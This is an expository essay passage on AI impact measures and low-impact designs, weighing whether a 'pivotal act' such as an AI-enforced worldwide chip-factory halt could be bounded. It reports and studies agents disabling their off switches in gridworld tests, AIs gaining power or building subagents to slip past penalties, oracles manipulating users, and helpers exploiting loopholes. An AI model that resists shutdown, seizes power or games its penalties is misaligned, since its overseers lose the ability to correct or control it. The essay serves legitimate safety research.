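The reachability of state y from state x is γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y under its policy π, and γ is a discount of at most 1. If a step is one month, γ is 0.99 and the AI could restore the chip industry to its baseline state in 36 months, the reachability of that state is 0.99³⁶, or about 0.70. The simplest penalty is 1 minus the reachability of the baseline state, or about 0.30 in this example. If γ is 1, the penalty is zero, because it depends only on whether the AI could ever restore the industry. The insulin halt has a penalty of 1 for either value of γ, because nobody can revive the people who died.

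That penalty is the same for one death as for a million, so Krakovna and colleagues prefer a measure they call relative reachability:

d = (1/|S|) Σ_s max(reach(s′; s) − reach(s_t; s), 0)

S is the set of all states, s′ is the baseline state and s_t is the current state. The formula averages the loss of reachability over all states and ignores any gain. Suppose the states fall into three equal groups: people alive with a chip industry, people alive without one, and nobody alive. After the halt, with γ at 1, the AI could still reach all three groups, so d is 0. If an AI killed everyone in a world that would otherwise have survived, it could reach only the last group, and d would be 2/3.

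Ignoring gains also changes the result for a rescue. If hostile AI would have killed everyone in the baseline, the chip halt makes worlds with living people reachable again. Those are gains, so the rescue itself adds no penalty, however large it is. The argument that a low-impact AI must refuse to save the world therefore fails here, because it depends on the penalty counting every difference. Relative reachability with γ = 1 and gains ignored was one of the penalties under which the agent in the conveyor-belt experiment left the rescued vase alone.

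It is less clear that a real halt would be reversible. Over ten years firms go bankrupt and engineers retire, and the world never returns to exactly the state it would have been in. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) point out in *SafeLife 1.0* that such measures are especially hard to apply in an environment with random events, because nearly every state the agent visits is unique. Designers would have to group similar states together, which means deciding which differences matter. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that people could help weight the states.

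A worse problem is that reachability depends on what the AI could do, regardless of what it intends to do. An AI that put every member of every government under house arrest could release them, so with γ at 1 the arrests would incur almost no penalty, apart from any irreversible consequences. Gaining power isn't penalized either, since it only makes more states reachable. In a test with an off switch, agents penalized only for losses of reachability disabled the switch when the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, while agents also penalized for gains left it alone. So the measure that penalizes the chip halt least gives no protection from the AI while it is enforcing the halt.

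### Attainable utility

Turner designed his measure to count gains in power. He first proposed it in a forum post, writing as TurnTrout, in *towards a new impact measure*, and Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, gave it a formal version:

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

adjusted reward = r(s, a) − λ · Penalty / Scale

The designers give the AI a set of auxiliary goals besides its task. These goals can be random, and the AI need not pursue them. An action has a high impact if it makes the AI much better or much worse at reaching them. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the AI could collect for auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. ∅ means doing nothing, r is the reward for the task, and λ plays the same role as μ earlier.

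For example, suppose there are three auxiliary goals and the AI could earn 10 points on each if it did nothing. The operators make a one-time offer of control over the world's chip factories, which would raise the attainable points to 20, 30 and 40. The penalty is the total change, 60, divided by the original total, 30, which gives 2. At λ = 0.67, the default in the 2019 experiments, the AI loses 1.34 points for a task worth 1, so it refuses. If it could stop the factories without gaining any new capabilities, the attainable points might be 10, 10 and 9. The AI would then lose about 0.02 points and go ahead. This measure can therefore permit a vast change to the world if the AI ends up about as powerful as before.

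One way to measure impact compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, rather than with a world in which the AI never acted. Once the AI has incurred the penalty for a change, it gains nothing by reversing the change, so this measure removes the motive to undo a rescue. But if the pivotal act is a halt that would lapse without enforcement, the AI could incur a new penalty each time it renewed the halt.

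The order to switch off afterwards creates another difficulty, because an AI that shuts itself down can no longer pursue any goal. Its attainable points fall to zero, so the penalty equals the full scale. In the 2019 experiments, an agent with λ above 1 never entered the goal square, because doing so ended the episode and the penalty for that exceeded the reward for reaching the goal. Operators who want the AI off after ten years should therefore arrange for it to shut down by default. If doing nothing leads to shutdown, the AI incurs no penalty for accepting it, while resisting it is penalized as a large gain in power.

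Whether the measure restrains the AI during the ten years depends on how powerful the AI already is. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that will shut down unless it disables a switch within two steps. If its only auxiliary goal is to stay on and its discount factor γ is 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 250 points and doing nothing is worth 249, because the agent could still disable it on the next step. The penalty for disabling the switch is therefore 1 point, instead of the 250 that separate staying on from shutting down. They correct this small penalty by comparing what would happen if the agent then did nothing for several more steps, when it would be too late to disable the switch.

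The fix works because the chance to act expires. But a very capable AI might be able to seize the chip factories this year, next year or the year after. It would then lose little by waiting, and seizing them now would change little. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, prove a general result of this kind. If an agent can certainly get from one state to another and back, in at most k steps each way, then the two states differ in value by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ) for any goal worth up to 1 point per step. With γ at 0.996 and k at 10, this is about 9.8 points out of a possible 250. They present this as an advantage, since the penalty is light for actions that are easy to reverse, but for a pivotal act it is a weakness. The penalty would be heavy for a weak AI that the operators were about to make strong, and light for one that could take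 over the factories in ten steps and give them back in ten more.

An AI can also avoid gaining power itself by building another AI, called a subagent, that gains it instead. Naiff and Goel explain that measures of the first AI's own abilities don't cover a subagent it doesn't control. A penalty on gaining power can then fail, although a penalty on losing abilities still works. In our example, the AI could build an independent machine to police the chip factories for ten years. The number of points the AI could attain might barely change, while the machine held all the power that had worried the operators.

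The insulin halt would probably get the same verdict as the chip halt, since the deaths of strangers with diabetes hardly affect an AI's ability to pursue random goals. Turner and colleagues concede that an agent may have distant effects that its auxiliary values do not reflect. A contributor to *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* suggests choosing auxiliary goals that cover more of what people care about. The contributor thinks that it may be impossible to design a useful measure that contains no human values, but that the measure only has to be easier to design than a full account of those values. But if the measure needs human values to tell the two halts apart, the proposal loses some of its simplicity.

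### Tests in gridworlds and SafeLife

Turner and colleagues tested their impact measure on five small grids. They gave the agent 30 random auxiliary goals and one point for completing its task, and secretly deducted two points from its evaluation if it caused a particular side effect. The full version of their method planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the grid. They compared this version with an agent with no penalty, with relative reachability, and with weakened versions of their method.

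| What the agent should avoid | Agents that failed |
|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | No penalty |
| Bumping into a person | No penalty |
| Disabling its off switch | No penalty; relative reachability; attainable utility without planning, with the starting state as baseline, or counting only losses |
| Rescuing a vase and then putting it back on the belt | Relative reachability; attainable utility with the never-acted baseline |
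| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Attainable utility with the starting state as baseline |

The full version passed all five tests. On the crate grid, five random goals were enough, which supports the idea that damage tends to interfere with many goals at once. The relative reachability measure in this comparison used the never-acted baseline. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass every test too if it instead compared each action with doing nothing now and also counted gains.

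These grids had dozens of states at most, while SafeLife has billions. Wainwright and Eckersley based it on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. The agent earns points for creating patterns in blue squares or removing red cells. Fragile green patterns, which earn it nothing, grow nearby. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been if the agent had done nothing. Random processes can make that outcome vary, so Wainwright and Eckersley average over 1,000 board states with the agent's actions and 1,000 without. Agents trained only on points did their tasks well but caused large side effects.

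Turner and colleagues then added the attainable-utility penalty with a single auxiliary goal. They let an agent wander at random for 100,000 steps, trained a small network to compress what it saw into one number, and used that number as the goal. On the easiest building task, the penalized agent caused 27.8% of the side effects of an agent trained the same way without the penalty, and it earned slightly more reward. On a harder version, it caused 63% of the side effects and earned less reward. On a removal task, it caused about 75% of the side effects. On boards where new cells appeared at random, it caused 39% of the side effects and earned 111% of the unpenalized agent's reward.

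The experiments also included a simple penalty for changing cells from their starting state. On static boards, it often prevented more side effects than the attainable-utility penalty did, but it reduced the agent's reward. On boards with random growth, the agent usually earned no reward and moved erratically. This supports the objection that a penalty on world states punishes every change equally. The attainable-utility agent could move a crate and put it back later with little penalty. But its penalty also needed tuning, and when the weight λ was high enough, the agent stopped moving.

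Surprisingly, one arbitrary goal protects patterns that the agent has no reason to value. In all these tests, though, the side effects were damage that the task did not require, and no task involved reshaping most of the board or overpowering anyone. The tests are evidence that the penalty can make an agent careful on small jobs, but they provide almost no evidence about a worldwide halt.

More recent work applies the idea to agents that run on language models. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, object that the original method requires designers to compute the best attainable value for every auxiliary goal, gives no principled way to choose λ and guarantees nothing about how often the agent will do harm. They replace the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers, which can be weaker models, and penalize an action when its scores differ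 from those of a cautious default. After each action they update λ:

λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(ℓ_t − α)

Here ℓ_t is the observed harm, α is the tolerated rate of harm, and η sets the size of the adjustment. In the experiments, weak overseers constrained a stronger coding agent that was deliberately misaligned, and the rate of violations stayed close to the target. This guarantee suits an agent that takes thousands of small actions, because the penalty tightens after each failure, but a worldwide chip halt might allow only one failure.

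### Whether terrible outcomes have more impact than good ones

All these measures rely on the hope that catastrophes can be recognized by their size or by the power an AI must gain to cause them. In a discussion of Turner's list of requirements for a good impact measure, someone challenged others to name a terrible outcome with low "objective impact", and Christiano took up the challenge. Objective impact is Turner's term for change that matters to agents with almost any goals, such as a meteor strike.

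Christiano wants AI to help people design and enforce agreements against dangerous technologies, negotiate with rivals and improve institutions. He fears a gradual outcome in which AI makes the world change faster and become more complicated until people depend on it for everything and can no longer steer events. In that world, nobody dares to pause, because nobody trusts the others to pause too. He asked in what sense this outcome involves more objective impact than the help he wants.

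The chip halt makes his question harder to answer. It would be far more abrupt than any one month of the drift he describes, so a penalty on large changes could block the halt but allow the drift. Armstrong and Levinstein also acknowledge that a series of low-impact AIs might together have a large impact. They suggest making each AI indifferent to what the others do, but they call this a patch.

Turner replied that a good measure would limit how far each AI could push the world, and that the combined effect of several AIs should not exceed the sum of their limits. The measure would also prevent any one AI from surprising people with a sudden gain in ability. He thought this could slow things down and might make possible useful technical oracles that could help solve alignment. He admitted that using them would not be low-impact in any simple sense, but promised a way around this.

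This is a reasonable defence of impact measures for AIs whose owners adopt them. It doesn't help much with the problem that motivates a pivotal act, since careless groups could leave the penalty out. Christiano thought low objective impact would be valuable if everyone who could radically transform the world had agreed not to and feared doing so only by accident, but he considered this situation very unlikely. A successful chip halt might bring the world closer to it, but an AI under a strict penalty could not bring about the halt.

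Another commenter worried that an AI might threaten people with extreme suffering, which could require little physical change. A defender of the measure answered that such a threat would not be credible, because the penalty evaluates each action as if the AI did nothing afterwards. That answer depends on the victims knowing how the AI works, and it doesn't address Christiano's gradual case.

By July 2020, Turner no longer endorsed his list of requirements. He preferred to ask whether an AI could make what people want impossible or harder to get, and whether it could gain enough power to stop them from correcting it. His *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (2019), published under the name TurnTrout, had already rejected measuring impact through the state of the world. The focus on power continued in his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which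 includes the gridworld research.

TurnTrout still thought the research had produced valuable insights, but he accepted that it was reasonable to doubt how impact measures would help humanity reach a stable, good future. A reviewer of his original proposal wrote that he had taken the approach "far beyond what I thought was possible," though the review was negative on balance.

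## Ways to get one large effect from low-impact AIs

People want an impact penalty because they can't list every harm an AI might do. They can usually describe the one good effect they want, so Armstrong and Levinstein exempt that effect and keep the penalty for everything else. The AI then no longer has a reason to refuse, weaken or undo the job. They and others have suggested several ways to make the exemption, all of which suit giving a stock tip or deflecting an asteroid better than a pivotal act.

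### Exempting the intended effect

The most direct rule would exempt whatever follows from the completed task. In the Arbital article on low impact, Yudkowsky applies this rule to an AI told to paint every car pink. People will notice their pink cars, and the rule rightly exempts this, since the operators don't want the AI to interfere with anyone's eyesight to prevent it. But the AI might use a paint made of tiny self-replicating machines that keep copying themselves after the cars are pink and eat some bystanders. The rule exempts this because the copying also follows from the paint job.

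Suppose an AI's operators order it to disable the world's AI data centres so that nobody can train a dangerous AI, and it does so with a computer worm. A month later, the worm spreads to hospitals. A rule that exempts further consequences would exempt the spread to hospitals as well as the intended halt to dangerous AI training.

The natural fix is to exempt only the consequences people would accept. Yudkowsky objects that whether a consequence is acceptable depends on human values, and an AI that could already judge this would hardly need a penalty on all large changes.

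He also considers a test that doesn't mention values, which would penalize only consequences that are unusually large for the task. Most ways of painting a car pink lead people to see a pink car, and very few lead to a plague of machines, so only the plague would be penalized. But he then imagines an order to shut down a nuclear power plant, where the operators would want the AI to release as little radioactivity as possible, not the typical amount. The test looks even worse for a pivotal act. If most ways of stopping every AI project by force led to war, the AI would incur no penalty for starting one.

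Operators could also write the exemptions by hand. Yudkowsky thinks this might be enough for ordinary tasks, where the list is short. Exemptions for curing patients, for example, would cover their feeling healthier, living longer and using more resources. Naiff and Goel suggest that people might agree about impact more easily than about values. Gandhi and Hitler would both have called the invasion of Poland a large change, and designers can be cautious by counting an act as impactful if anybody thinks it is. This helps with defining the penalty but not the exemptions, which depend on which large changes are welcome, and Gandhi and Hitler would disagree about that. An AI that plans ahead may also have a reason to persuade its operators to add exemptions.

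Yudkowsky's fallback is to use the impact measure only as an alarm that shows the operators every large effect of a plan, sorted by size. This may be the most practical use of the measure for a pivotal act. The operators would see "disables hospital computers" before they released the worm, and could judge for themselves whether that was acceptable. But they would have to understand every item on the list, and the AI would no longer be limiting its own impact.

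### A message outside the penalty

Armstrong and Levinstein's simplest device exempts a single message. The AI sits in its sealed box and may send out one message, O. Another mechanism in the box sends a random message if the AI stays off, so there is a tiny chance that the same O would come out without the AI. Their penalty on coarse variables then becomes

R = max_w |P(V_w | X, O) − P(V_w | ¬X, O)|

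As before, X means that the AI is on, and V_w is the list of values that describes a possible world. Both probabilities are now conditional on O. Suppose O is a plan for halting every chip factory, and the operators carry it out. They would also carry it out if the random mechanism had produced the same message, so the factories stop in both cases and the halt adds nothing to R. If the AI also copied itself onto other computers, the penalty would count that, because it would happen only when the AI was on.

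This removes the AI's reason to refuse and leaves the message as its only way to influence the world. Armstrong and Levinstein are clear that it does nothing to make the message safe. A plan that halts the factories and also poisons everyone who carries it out adds as little to R as a plan that only halts the factories.

An AI could cause harm deliberately as well as by mistake. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, expect most question-answering AIs to have a motive to gain control over the world by manipulating users through their answers. One of their remedies is the counterfactual oracle, which chooses its answer as if nobody would ever read it. A mechanism occasionally hides the answer from everyone, and the oracle tries to give the answer that would best predict events in that case. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which the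 hiding happens only in the model the AI uses for planning.

Such an oracle has no incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies, but it suits forecasts better than plans. People can check a hidden forecast against what later happened, but they can't find out whether an unread plan would have worked. The oracle might identify the laboratory closest to building something dangerous, and the operators would still need to work out what to do about it.

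Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose limiting how much information the answer can carry. An AI that can only choose one plan from a list of a thousand sends about ten bits, which leaves little room for manipulation.

### Conditioning on announced success

Armstrong and Levinstein's next device also uses a choice from a list. They want some protection against a harmful message, so they no longer exempt its content. They first put something else in the box that could send a sensible message if the AI stayed off, such as a person, a chatbot or a random selector. A sensible message is then no longer evidence that the AI is on. But the AI now incurs the smallest penalty by imitating the chatbot perfectly, which makes it no more useful than the chatbot.

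To get more out of the AI, the operators promise to make an announcement, A, if things go well. In the example, the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and A is the announcement that this stock did better than all the others. If the AI is off, the box recommends a stock at random, so the probability of A without the AI is 1/1,000. The penalty is now conditional on A, as it was on O before. It measures the difference between the world in which the AI picked the winner and the world in which the random selector happened to pick it. These worlds look much alike, so the AI can give its best advice with little penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein call the AI a "probability pump" because it makes something likely that could have happened anyway.

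They stress that A must not be the AI's goal, because an AI with that goal could force the operators to make the announcement. Here, A only selects which worlds without the AI are used for comparison, and no AI exists in those worlds to fake the announcement.

In a pivotal version, people write a thousand plans for stopping every unsafe AI project, the AI chooses one, and A is the announcement, some years later, that the projects have stopped. For this to work, A must have a fair chance of happening without the AI. Armstrong and Levinstein set this condition, and a calculation with invented numbers shows why it is needed.

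Suppose the operators announce success by mistake one time in a million. In the stock example, a random pick wins one time in a thousand, so about 99.9% of the announcements made without the AI are true. But if a plan chosen without the AI has one chance in a trillion of stopping every project, only about one in a million of those announcements is true. The penalty would then compare the AI's world almost entirely with worlds in which the announced halt never happened. A real halt would count as an enormous difference, so the AI would again have a reason to refuse, or to cause the operators to announce success by mistake.

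People who think a pivotal act requires AI believe it has a tiny chance of happening without AI. Yudkowsky expects that agreements between governments would only delay the catastrophe, so for him the device fails at this step. Someone who gives a worldwide treaty a 1% chance could use the device, at least in principle. The AI would even have a reason to prefer treaty-like methods, because its impact is measured against worlds where people managed the halt by themselves.

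Announcing survival instead of a halt doesn't help, even though survival is far more likely than the stock outcome. Even a pessimist who puts the risk of catastrophe at 90% allows a 10% chance of survival. In most worlds where humanity survives, the reason is presumably that dangerous AI was harder to build than expected or safe AI was easier. A forced halt is a large impact compared with those worlds, because nobody had to shut anything down in them.

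The operators must also really intend to do what they say they would do without the AI. Buying a random stock is harmless, but carrying out a random plan for stopping every AI project could be disastrous. The operators could put human planners in the box instead of a random selector, and the base chance would then be those planners' own chance of success.

### Two AIs and an asteroid

Another method is to divide the job between two low-impact AIs, which can together deflect the asteroid that a single one would refuse to deflect. Aiming the laser takes two correct coordinates, so the operators build one AI for each. Alice is rewarded for the correct x-coordinate and Bob for the correct y-coordinate. Each considers only the worlds in which the other is off.

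| Alice | Bob | What happens | Which AI takes it into account |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | The laser hits the asteroid | Neither |
| On | Off | The laser misses for want of y | Alice |
| Off | On | The laser misses for want of x | Bob |
| Off | Off | The laser misses | Both, as the baseline |

Alice compares the second row with the fourth. The asteroid strikes the Earth in both, so giving the correct x-coordinate earns Alice the reward and adds almost nothing to the penalty. Bob reasons the same way from the third row. The operators have made it nearly certain that both AIs are on, so the laser receives both coordinates and hits the asteroid. If Alice tried to escape from its box or hide something dangerous in the coordinate, the second row would differ from the fourth, which would raise the penalty.

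When Armstrong first described this on a forum, several readers thought that he was trying to outwit something cleverer than himself. A capable AI, they argued, would suspect the trick and give a wrong coordinate. Armstrong's answer is in *Utility vs Probability*, a post in which he shows that designers can get the behaviour of a false belief by changing the AI's goal. Suppose Alice is choosing between two outputs. The expected advantage of the first is

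P(on) · Δ_on + P(off) · Δ_off

where Δ_on is how much better the first output is if Bob is on, and Δ_off is how much better it is if Bob is off. The designers fix Alice's utility at the same constant in every world where Bob is on. Δ_on is then zero, and the better output is whichever is better when Bob is off, even if the chance of that is one in a million. Alice can know perfectly well that Bob is on. There is no deception to discover, because Alice has nothing to gain or lose in the worlds where Bob is on.

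This works only if Alice can't affect whether Bob is on. If Alice could, a low constant would give Alice a reason to switch Bob off, and a high one would give Alice a reason to keep Bob running. Designers can choose a constant that makes Alice indifferent to whether Bob is on, but that indifference may not last. *Utility vs Probability* gives the example of an AI that doesn't care how a coin lands until somebody it dislikes bets on the coin.

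Alice still answers if there is a small chance that Bob's coordinate will turn up by some other route, which was another doubt about this approach. If a random y-coordinate would hit one time in 10,000, and the rescue has an impact of 1,000 on the scale used earlier, Alice's output has an expected impact of 0.1. With μ at 0.1, that lowers her score by only 0.01 out of a possible 1.

More seriously, a reader pointed out that because Alice acts as if the asteroid will strike, it may ignore harm that would only be felt after the strike. The reader's example was an AI that raises money through a Ponzi scheme and recruits only people who won't want their savings back before the asteroid arrives. In a pivotal act, the threat would be hostile AI instead of an asteroid.

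Commenting on Armstrong's *Paper on reduced impact ideas* (2017), the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy doubted that the asteroid example needed the device. With a mathematical model of the laser and the asteroid, she wrote, people could ask a safe mathematical oracle. Without one, the AI has to work out the physics, and even a "correct x coordinate" might be dangerous because it could affect the world in unintended ways. A commenter on another copy of the post, *link paper on reduced impact ideas*, replied that the asteroid only illustrates how two uncoordinated AIs can each keep their impact low. That is fair, but a pivotal act has no neat mathematical model, so Kosoy's worry about the case without a model applies to it.

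### Cutting a pivotal plan in half

The asteroid problem is already divided into x and y. Most problems aren't, but a commenter found a way to divide any yes-or-no question. Suppose the operators have a list of 1,024 plans and want to know which one would stop every unsafe AI project. They can find that plan's number with ten yes-or-no questions, one for each binary digit.

For each digit, they also pick an unimportant question that the AIs can answer but people can't, and whose answer is equally likely to be yes or no. Bob answers the unimportant question. Alice reports only whether the answers to the two questions are the same or different. If Alice reports "different" and Bob reports "yes", the answer about the digit is "no". Each AI acts as if the other's report were a coin flip, and combining either report with a coin flip gives a random answer. So each AI can treat its own report as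 harmless, even though the two reports together identify the plan.

Neither AI would refuse, which answers the objection that the act is too large. But the setup also removes the penalty for the act's side effects, because they occur only if the operators carry out the right plan, and neither AI takes that case into account. If the careful plan with 5 units of side effects and the rougher one with 105 would both work, Alice and Bob have no reason to prefer the careful one. This doesn't matter for the asteroid, because everybody knows what happens when an asteroid misses. For a pivotal act, the operators would have to make sure beforehand that every plan on the list was acceptable. People would also have to invent all 1,024 plans, since the AIs could only tell them which one would work.

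The halves could also be actions instead of answers. Alice might gain access to the control systems of every chip factory, while Bob works out which commands would stop the machines without wrecking them. But unlike an x-coordinate without its y, Alice's half would be useful by itself. If Bob were off, a government or a thief might take her access and use it for something else. A good penalty would count that risk, so Alice would probably refuse. The method therefore requires halves that are worthless alone, and a plan for overpowering other people can rarely be divided that way.

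### AIs that can see each other

Machines that move around and respond to events would also have to enforce a worldwide halt for years. Armstrong and Levinstein admit that their method fails in this kind of situation. If Alice and Bob are robots and meet, each must keep acting as if the other were off while watching it work. Each would need increasingly complicated explanations for what it sees, and its behaviour becomes undefined.

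Alice could instead stay in the box and design a helper to go outside. But Alice's penalty covers only the worlds in which Bob is off, so a helper would count as low-impact if it aimed the laser properly when Bob is off and did something terrible when Bob is on. Armstrong and Levinstein give a concept that fits this pattern, in which nothing happens if the other AI is off and a nuclear war starts if it is on.

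A person would reject that concept as artificial, but it is hard to explain why in a form a machine could use. The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same difficulty with the invented colour "grue", which applies to things that are green until a certain date and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined before that date fits "grue" as well as it fits "green".

Armstrong tried to rule out such concepts in a later post, *presidents asteroids natural categories and reduced impact*. Under his rule, the helper's goals may refer only to events whose probability changes by a factor of less than 100 when the other AI goes from off to on. Seeing the other robot at work is almost impossible if its AI is off and almost certain if it is on, so the helper can't base its behaviour on that. Aiming the laser correctly cuts the chance of a strike by a factor of about ten, which is within the limit.

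A commenter asked about a helper that builds a second helper, which starts a nuclear war only if the other AI is on. Armstrong conceded that a hundredfold increase in the probability of nuclear war would not be safe. He proposed lowering the limit to a factor of two and exempting only an announcement that the asteroid had missed.

Suppose, for illustration, that humanity has a 10% chance of surviving without the pivotal act and that the chance of nuclear war is 0.1%. The limit of 100 lets the helpers raise the chance of survival to 99%, but also lets them raise the chance of war to 10%. The limit of two keeps the chance of war at or below 0.2%, but caps the chance of survival at 20%. To do better, the operators have to exempt an announcement of success, and they again need a good outcome that could plausibly have happened without the AI.

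Armstrong wrote that he wasn't sure the idea was sound. He listed two failures he called graceful, in which the AI finds no acceptable helper or does very little. In the bad failure, the restrictions on artificial concepts fail and the helper's behaviour becomes undefined. With a laser, that might mean a missed asteroid or something worse, but if the machines were able to shut down every AI project in the world, nobody could rely on being able to stop them.

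### The backup AI

The asteroid device deliberately uses a second AI to get past the penalty, but Armstrong noticed that this can also happen by accident. Yudkowsky describes the case on Arbital as the problem of the backup AGI. Two AIs are given the same order and share the work, and if either one does nothing, the other does the whole job. Removing one AI's contribution would therefore leave the world almost the same, so each AI counts its own impact as close to zero, although together they may change a great deal.

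Operators might be tempted to exploit this by ordering two AIs to stop every unsafe project. Both AIs would accept the order but carry it out carelessly. If each would use the rougher plan, the 105 units of side effects would happen even if the other did nothing, so neither AI would count them, and both would act as if they had no penalty.

The result depends on whether the job needs both AIs and on what each assumes about the other:

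| | Each AI assumes the other is off | Each AI assumes the other is on |
|---|---|---|
| Either AI could do the whole job | Each counts the whole job and refuses | Each counts almost nothing and acts |
| The job needs both AIs | Each counts almost nothing and acts | Each counts the whole job and refuses |

The asteroid case is in the lower left of the table and the backup AI is in the upper right. To prevent the backup problem, designers can make each AI assume that the other is off, but this also makes each AI willing to supply half of a larger plan.

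An AI might also create the problem for itself. Yudkowsky imagines one that builds a backup during its first task, which seems harmless because the two AIs will only do what the first would have done alone. By the second task the backup exists, and both AIs count themselves as harmless. If designers make the AI consider its impact across all its tasks, it has a reason to steer its programmers towards less impactful orders.

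Even a team that builds only one AI may run into a version of this. Armstrong and Levinstein note that if the starting signal failed, people would probably try again, so the world in which the AI never started would soon contain the same AI. They think designers could make the AI ignore such later attempts. Rival projects are harder to ignore, because they are the reason for the pivotal act. If the AI expects a rival's AI to carry out the same halt in six months, its own halt brings it forward by only six months, so the penalty is small.

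## Whether preventing unsafe AI can be a bounded task

The proposal uses an impact penalty to limit how an AI does its job, and it also limits the job itself so that the AI can finish and stop. An AI can clearly finish filling a cauldron or painting a car, but it may never finish preventing unsafe AI.

### What makes a goal a task

Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* defines a task as a goal that an AI can satisfy as fully as possible by working on a bounded part of space, for a limited time, with limited effort. The limit on effort is the hardest to meet.

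Mickey's enchanted broom fails to meet it even if Mickey sets a deadline of 1 pm and accepts anything above 90% as full. The goal then concerns one cauldron and one morning, but another bucket still makes success slightly more likely. The broom can therefore choose from an endless series of policies, π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on, with

E[U | π₁] < E[U | π₂] < E[U | π₃] < …

Here U is 1 if the cauldron is full in time and 0 otherwise, and each policy takes more effort than the one before. A broom that maximizes its expected score always prefers the next policy, so the goal isn't a task for that broom.

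Filling the cauldron becomes a bounded task if the broom accepts any policy with an expected score of at least 0.95. Filling it once, carefully, meets that threshold, so the broom gains nothing by adding another bucket. This way of choosing is called satisficing, and Arbital cautiously treats the result as a real task.

A rule that the broom must fill the cauldron by 1 pm sets a minimum result but doesn't limit effort. The broom could satisfy it by flooding the workshop, or by filling the cauldron and then destroying the world after 1 pm. It could even rewrite itself as a maximizer, since a maximizer would fill the cauldron too. So a task-limited AI still needs an impact penalty and a design that makes it stop trying once the result is good enough. Researchers call the second requirement mild optimization and don't yet know how to achieve it.

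Bounding the AI's top-level goal isn't enough either. The processes that manage its memory, gather information and check its work each need their own standard of "good enough". Arbital's example is a subprocess that tries to improve memory efficiency "as far as possible". It has no finishing point, so in a very capable AI it might go on acquiring computers long after the cauldron was full. Similarly, if operators order an AI to shut down one illegal data centre, a subprocess might search for such data centres as thoroughly as it can. The shutdown is bounded, but the search could continue indefinitely, because more cameras or intercepted messages could always make it more thorough.

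None of these limits requires human supervision. A commenter on the Arbital page says that "task AI" sounds like an AI that doesn't act on its own, but is meant to describe a satisficing agent that may be autonomous. An AI could work unsupervised for years and still be task-directed, as long as its job had an end.

### A sample order

In an online discussion of AI safety strategies, one participant wrote an example of a pivotal order, each part of which raises a different difficulty. The operator asks the AI for the power to shut down unsafe AI projects with as little disruption as possible, and tells it to interpret the request as intended.

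"Give me the ability to shut-down" is a clever way to begin the instruction, because the AI's work ends once it has built a means of shutdown and handed it over, without having to shut anything down itself. The operator would still have to say how reliable that means must be. A threshold such as 95% would avoid the endless series of policies that "as reliable as possible" would bring back.

Preventing unsafe AI projects requires someone to judge which projects are unsafe. A project may be dangerous because its AI won't follow orders, or because its AI will follow the orders of a reckless owner. If the task-limited AI makes this judgment, its work continues for as long as people start new projects. If the operator makes it, the AI's task stays bounded, but the operator has to know what every laboratory is doing, including the secret ones, and will probably ask an AI to find out.

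"For the foreseeable future" sets no end date, and even a small, constant yearly chance that some project escapes the halt and builds a dangerous AI would add up over time.

| Chance of an escape each year | No escape in 10 years | No escape in 50 years | No escape in 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% |

The 95% threshold that made filling the cauldron a task does not make lasting prevention one. If the annual risk of failure is constant, the chance of lasting success eventually falls below 95% and approaches zero. That chance can stay above 95% forever only if the annual risk keeps shrinking. For example, a risk of 2% in the first year that halved every year afterwards would give a total chance of success of about 96%. An AI that had to achieve this by policing the world would have to get better at it every year,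 without end, while its opponents' algorithms also improved. Lasting prevention is therefore not a task for the AI under Arbital's definition.

Operators could avoid ongoing policing by ordering a single act with lasting results. If the AI destroyed chip factories, for example, people could use the time before they were rebuilt to solve alignment, which would reduce the later risk. The AI's part would then be bounded. But the operators would have to guess how much time was needed, and if they guessed too low, they would have to give the order again.

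The sample order instead has the AI give people a lasting power. The AI's task ends on the day it hands over that power, and whoever holds it takes on the endless work of preventing unsafe AI.

The next phrase, "minimizing disruption to the current world order / status quo", raises the problem of effort again. There is always some disruption left to remove, such as an angry official or a newspaper article about the halt. In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky warned that a naive version of this instruction ends with the whole universe arranged to keep "impact" as low as possible. The operator could instead ask for disruption below a fixed limit, if there were a satisfactory way to measure it. The phrase also conflicts with the start of the order. Anyone able to shut down any AI project on Earth would have power over every government and company that depended on AI, which would change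 the world order even if the handover disturbed nobody.

The instruction "Interpret all of this in the way I intend" is meant to fill the gaps in everything before it. Following it is easier than understanding what is good for humanity, since the AI only has to work out what one person meant on one occasion, but this still requires modeling that person's mind well. The behaviorist genie, a type of task-directed AI listed on Arbital, would understand materials and machines very well but model human minds only in limited ways or not at all, so it would probably be unable to follow this instruction.

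### The people who hold the power

Under the sample order, a genie's owners would face the temptation that Arbital calls an "ongoing moral hazard" for the foreseeable future. If they can shut down unsafe projects, they can also shut down a business rival's project or a hostile government's and call it unsafe. They could do this without bad intent, because "unsafe" has no sharp boundary and each extension can look like ordinary caution. After twenty years, the people in control may also be quite different from those who asked for the power.

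A single act with lasting results creates less temptation if the operators switch the AI off afterwards. Operators who want a lasting power could require several people to agree before anyone uses it, or ask for a device that can only stop the training of new AIs. These precautions are sensible, but somebody must be able to revise them when they turn out to be wrong, and that person faces the same temptation.

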